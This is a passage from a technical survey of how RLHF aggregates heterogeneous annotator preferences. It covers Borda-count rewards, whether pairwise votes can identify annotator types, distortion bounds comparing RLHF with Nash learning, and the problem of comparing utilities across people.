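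The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues reused their short-sentence and long-sentence language models as annotators, with length-normalised choices. For each of 32,768 pairs of sentences, they collected a vote from one of the two annotators, picked at random. A language model trained on these votes produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model. When they instead used a single annotator that favoured both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly produced both and avoided medium-length ones.

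Both experiments used simulated annotators, so they don't measure how often real preference data produces such compromises. A compromise may be welcome when everyone has to share one reply, but it is a failure when the chatbot could have given each person what they wanted, or when the middle option is bad for everyone.

### What a single fitted reward represents

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward fitted to the choices of a mixed population ranks replies by Borda count, which here means a reply's average probability of being chosen over another reply. The term comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it.

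The proof is short. Let p(a,c) be the share of votes that a wins against c, and s the fitted score. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to s(a) is zero, so

Σ_c σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ_c p(a,c).

The left side is a's predicted total of wins, and the right side is its actual total. Both include one half for a's comparison with itself. If s(a) is higher than s(b), every term in a's predicted total is higher than the matching term in b's, so a's actual total is also higher.

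The theorem requires that the pairs be drawn uniformly at random, that the number of votes be unlimited, and that the reward model be free to give each reply any score. It does not require annotators to choose according to a Boltzmann model. It establishes only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, which matter under a KL penalty.

When annotators make no errors, Borda count amounts to replacing each person's reward for a reply with its percentile in her own ranking, then averaging the percentiles. This discards most of the information about how strongly she feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF would train the chatbot to mention the grants less,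 which would greatly harm the few students who need them.

Borda count also depends on which other replies are in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has an example with two equally common types of people. Each Borda count in the table includes the reply's comparison with itself, as one half:

| Reply | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward | Borda count, first two replies only | Borda count, all three |
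|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | | 0.34 |

The second reply has the higher average reward and narrowly wins when people compare only the first two. Adding a third reply that is nobody's favourite puts the first ahead, because type A prefers the third reply to the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order does match the order of average rewards when people's departures from the average are independent across replies and have the same distribution for each reply, under a mild technical condition. Ordinary noise fits this description, but differences between groups with opposed tastes do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the order of average rewards in every population from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

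Annotators can choose differently because they were given different instructions, just as they can because they have different tastes. In the public dataset HH-RLHF, some annotators judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 25.1% for one trained on both.

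Their remedy is to fit a distribution of scores for each reply, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. Ranking replies by a very low percentile of that distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% with the better of two versions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The rule makes sense for safety, where one serious objection should count heavily, but for matters of taste it would penalise any reply that some people love and others dislike.

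### Which populations pairwise votes can tell apart

Developers could fit a reward to each type of person in the pool if they could work out which types are there, but pairwise votes from unlabelled annotators often don't contain this information. The table compares three populations at λ = 1. In the second and third, the two halves of the population have exactly opposite rewards.

| Rewards for a, b and c | Votes on every pair | a chosen from all three | b chosen from all three | c chosen from all three |
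|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 for everyone | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2, 0, −2 for half and −2, 0, 2 for half | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| 0, 2, −2 for half and 0, −2, 2 for half | 50–50 | 12% | 44% | 44% |

The two populations produce the same pairwise vote shares because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, so the votes of two people with opposite preferences average to an even split. Even with millions of these votes, a developer could not tell whether annotators are indifferent or strongly divided. The developer could tell if annotators chose among all three replies.

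The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the general result that when annotators' tastes differ, pairwise preferences do not identify the distribution of tastes, and rankings of at least three replies are necessary. Drawing on econometrics, Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis argued in 2025 that such rankings are also sufficient. The standard argument in econometrics assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that only the weights differ between people, that everyone makes Gumbel errors of the same size, and that the features vary continuously across the menus.

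A small calculation shows what the third reply adds. Suppose a person values one reply more than its rivals by a small amount u, which varies between people, and is indifferent among the rivals. The share of people who pick that reply is approximately

1/2 + E[u]/4 with one rival, and
1/3 + 2E[u]/9 + E[u²]/27 with two.

The average of u² measures how strongly people feel, regardless of direction. The first expression doesn't include it because the logistic curve is symmetric about one half, but a menu of three options breaks that symmetry, so the second expression does.

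Zhibing Zhao, Peter Piech and Lirong Xia proved in 2016 that if nothing links the rewards of different options, even complete rankings of three options cannot always separate two Boltzmann types, but rankings of four can. Xiaomin Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that, given enough options, pairwise votes identify a mixture of exactly two Boltzmann types, except in special cases such as the mirror images in the table.

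The coffee experiment is consistent with this. When Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a mixture of two models instead of a single model, they recovered both annotators' tastes without labels. The same method failed on the short and long sentences. Identification guarantees only that the right answer fits unlimited data best, not that training will find it.

Knowing which votes came from the same person is often more useful than adding a third reply. In the second population of the table, someone who compares a with b twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, against 50% if everyone is indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies what such repeated votes can reveal. It adds that some annotators may have no preference, or find the replies incomparable, but have to pick one anyway, which also can't be seen from anonymous votes. It concludes that a better estimator cannot make these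 distinctions if the data don't contain them. Storing an anonymous annotator number with each vote takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### How much average utility RLHF can lose

Even if developers cannot identify the types, they may still do well enough on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the worst possible loss, using what they call the distortion of a training method. This is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means people might get half the average utility that was possible.

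They make these assumptions:

- Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1.
- Everyone has the same λ. (The paper calls it β.)
- The number of voters is unlimited, and each may give as little as one vote.
- The two replies in a comparison are independent draws from a distribution μ.
- Training may choose any policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

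With utilities limited to this range, λ = 4.6 means that someone choosing between the best and worst possible replies picks the worse reply 1% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a small minority has utility 1 for one special reply and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a tiny utility for every reply except the special one. The group sizes can be set so that every pair splits 50–50, and then a method that sees one vote per person cannot find the special reply except by luck. Its average utility is higher than that of the others by a factor of

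D = (λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)),

which is 2.34 at λ = 4.6 and close to λ/2 when λ is large.

Nash learning, the method that looks for a policy no rival can beat, achieves this bound exactly. Let ℓ = (σ(λ) − 1/2)/λ. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve gives

σ(λ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ λ(u/4 − ℓv).

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best allowed policy, so the average of the left side is at least zero, and therefore the average of the right side is too. If W is average utility, then W(Nash)/4 ≥ ℓ W(best), so W(best)/W(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

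RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit it picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most D² but at least about λ for large λ. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in λ. The construction has three replies:

| Reply | Utility for the majority | Utility for a tiny minority | Place in the comparisons | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/λ | 0 | Rare | Nearly one half |
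| b | 0 | 1 | Rare | Nearly one half |
| c | 1 | 0 | In almost all of them | Almost never |

Almost every vote on a or b compares it with c, so the fitted scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both nearly always lose, but the small minority can give b slightly more wins than a, which gives b the higher score. The KL limit rules out c, the reply most people want, so RLHF puts almost all its probability on b. At λ = 5, a minority of 2.5% is enough to cause this, even though a is then worth about 8 times as much as b on average. At λ = 10, a minority of one in 5,000 is enough, and a is worth 500 times as much.

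Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on comparing replies that the chatbot would hardly ever give, and they leave open what happens when μ is the reference model itself. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no limit, even for a fixed λ, if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently. This matters for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one score per chatbot and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

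Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer the open question in RLHF's favour. They still assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, but they study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a fitted reward can be. Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio of a reply's probability under μ to its probability under the reference model. For a representative range of KL strengths, the distortion is of order λB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When μ equals the reference model, the distortion is of order λ, which is the best possible up to a constant.

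| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | About λ/2 | Between about λ and λ²/4 |
| KL limit, independent pairs | About λ/2 | Can be exponential in λ |
| KL limit, correlated pairs | About λ/2 | Unlimited |
| Clipped reward, mismatch B | About λ/2 | Of order λB |
| Clipped reward, no mismatch | About λ/2 | Of order λ |

The two papers are compatible. The first shows that RLHF has no good guarantee for arbitrary comparison data, and the second identifies the mismatch as the cause of the exponential loss. Because B is a logarithm, a reply that is a thousand times more common in the comparisons than under the reference model contributes only 6.9 to B. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is more reassuring for developers who collect votes on their own model's replies than for those who train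 on public datasets of other models' replies. But these bounds give only the rate of growth, so one can't calculate the worst case for actual values of λ and B, as one can for Nash learning.

All these bounds assume that everyone gets the same policy. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, such as an age band or a profession. Their method achieves the bound D in every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite reply and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

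They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which pools everyone's votes, was worse for that group than random serving. The researchers chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so groups chosen without it might gain less.

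### Comparing utilities across people

Averaging people's utilities is meaningful only if a unit of reward is worth the same for each person. We cannot establish this from votes, because each person's choices determine only the product of her rationality parameter λ and her reward.

In the first example of this section, the minority preferred b by 5 at λ = 1. They would vote identically if they were careful judges with mild preferences, preferring b by only 1 with λ = 5. The average reward would then favour a, by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, instead of favouring b by 0.8. The claim that RLHF picked the wrong reply therefore depends entirely on the assumption that both groups have the same λ. Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. both make that assumption, but it is doubtful for real annotators, who differ in attention and expertise as well as in how much they care.

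Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it also needs a common zero. Dividing the rewards in the example by 5 puts them in the range from 0 to 1, with λ = 5. If each group's less preferred reply has utility 0, the averages are 0.24 for a and 0.4 for b, and choosing a gives a distortion of 1.67. If the majority values a at 1 and b at 0.6, the votes stay the same, but the averages become 0.6 and 0.76 and the distortion falls to 1.27.

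Researchers can get a common scale from outside the votes, but each method requires a judgement. Using ratings, as in the coffee study, assumes that everyone means the same thing by the same number. Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives everyone equal influence, including people who barely care. Estimating each annotator's λ from questions with known answers assumes that people are as consistent about matters of taste as they are about facts. Researchers who prove a theorem about average utility should state which of these methods it relies on, and those who run an experiment can check whether their conclusion holds under a different method.
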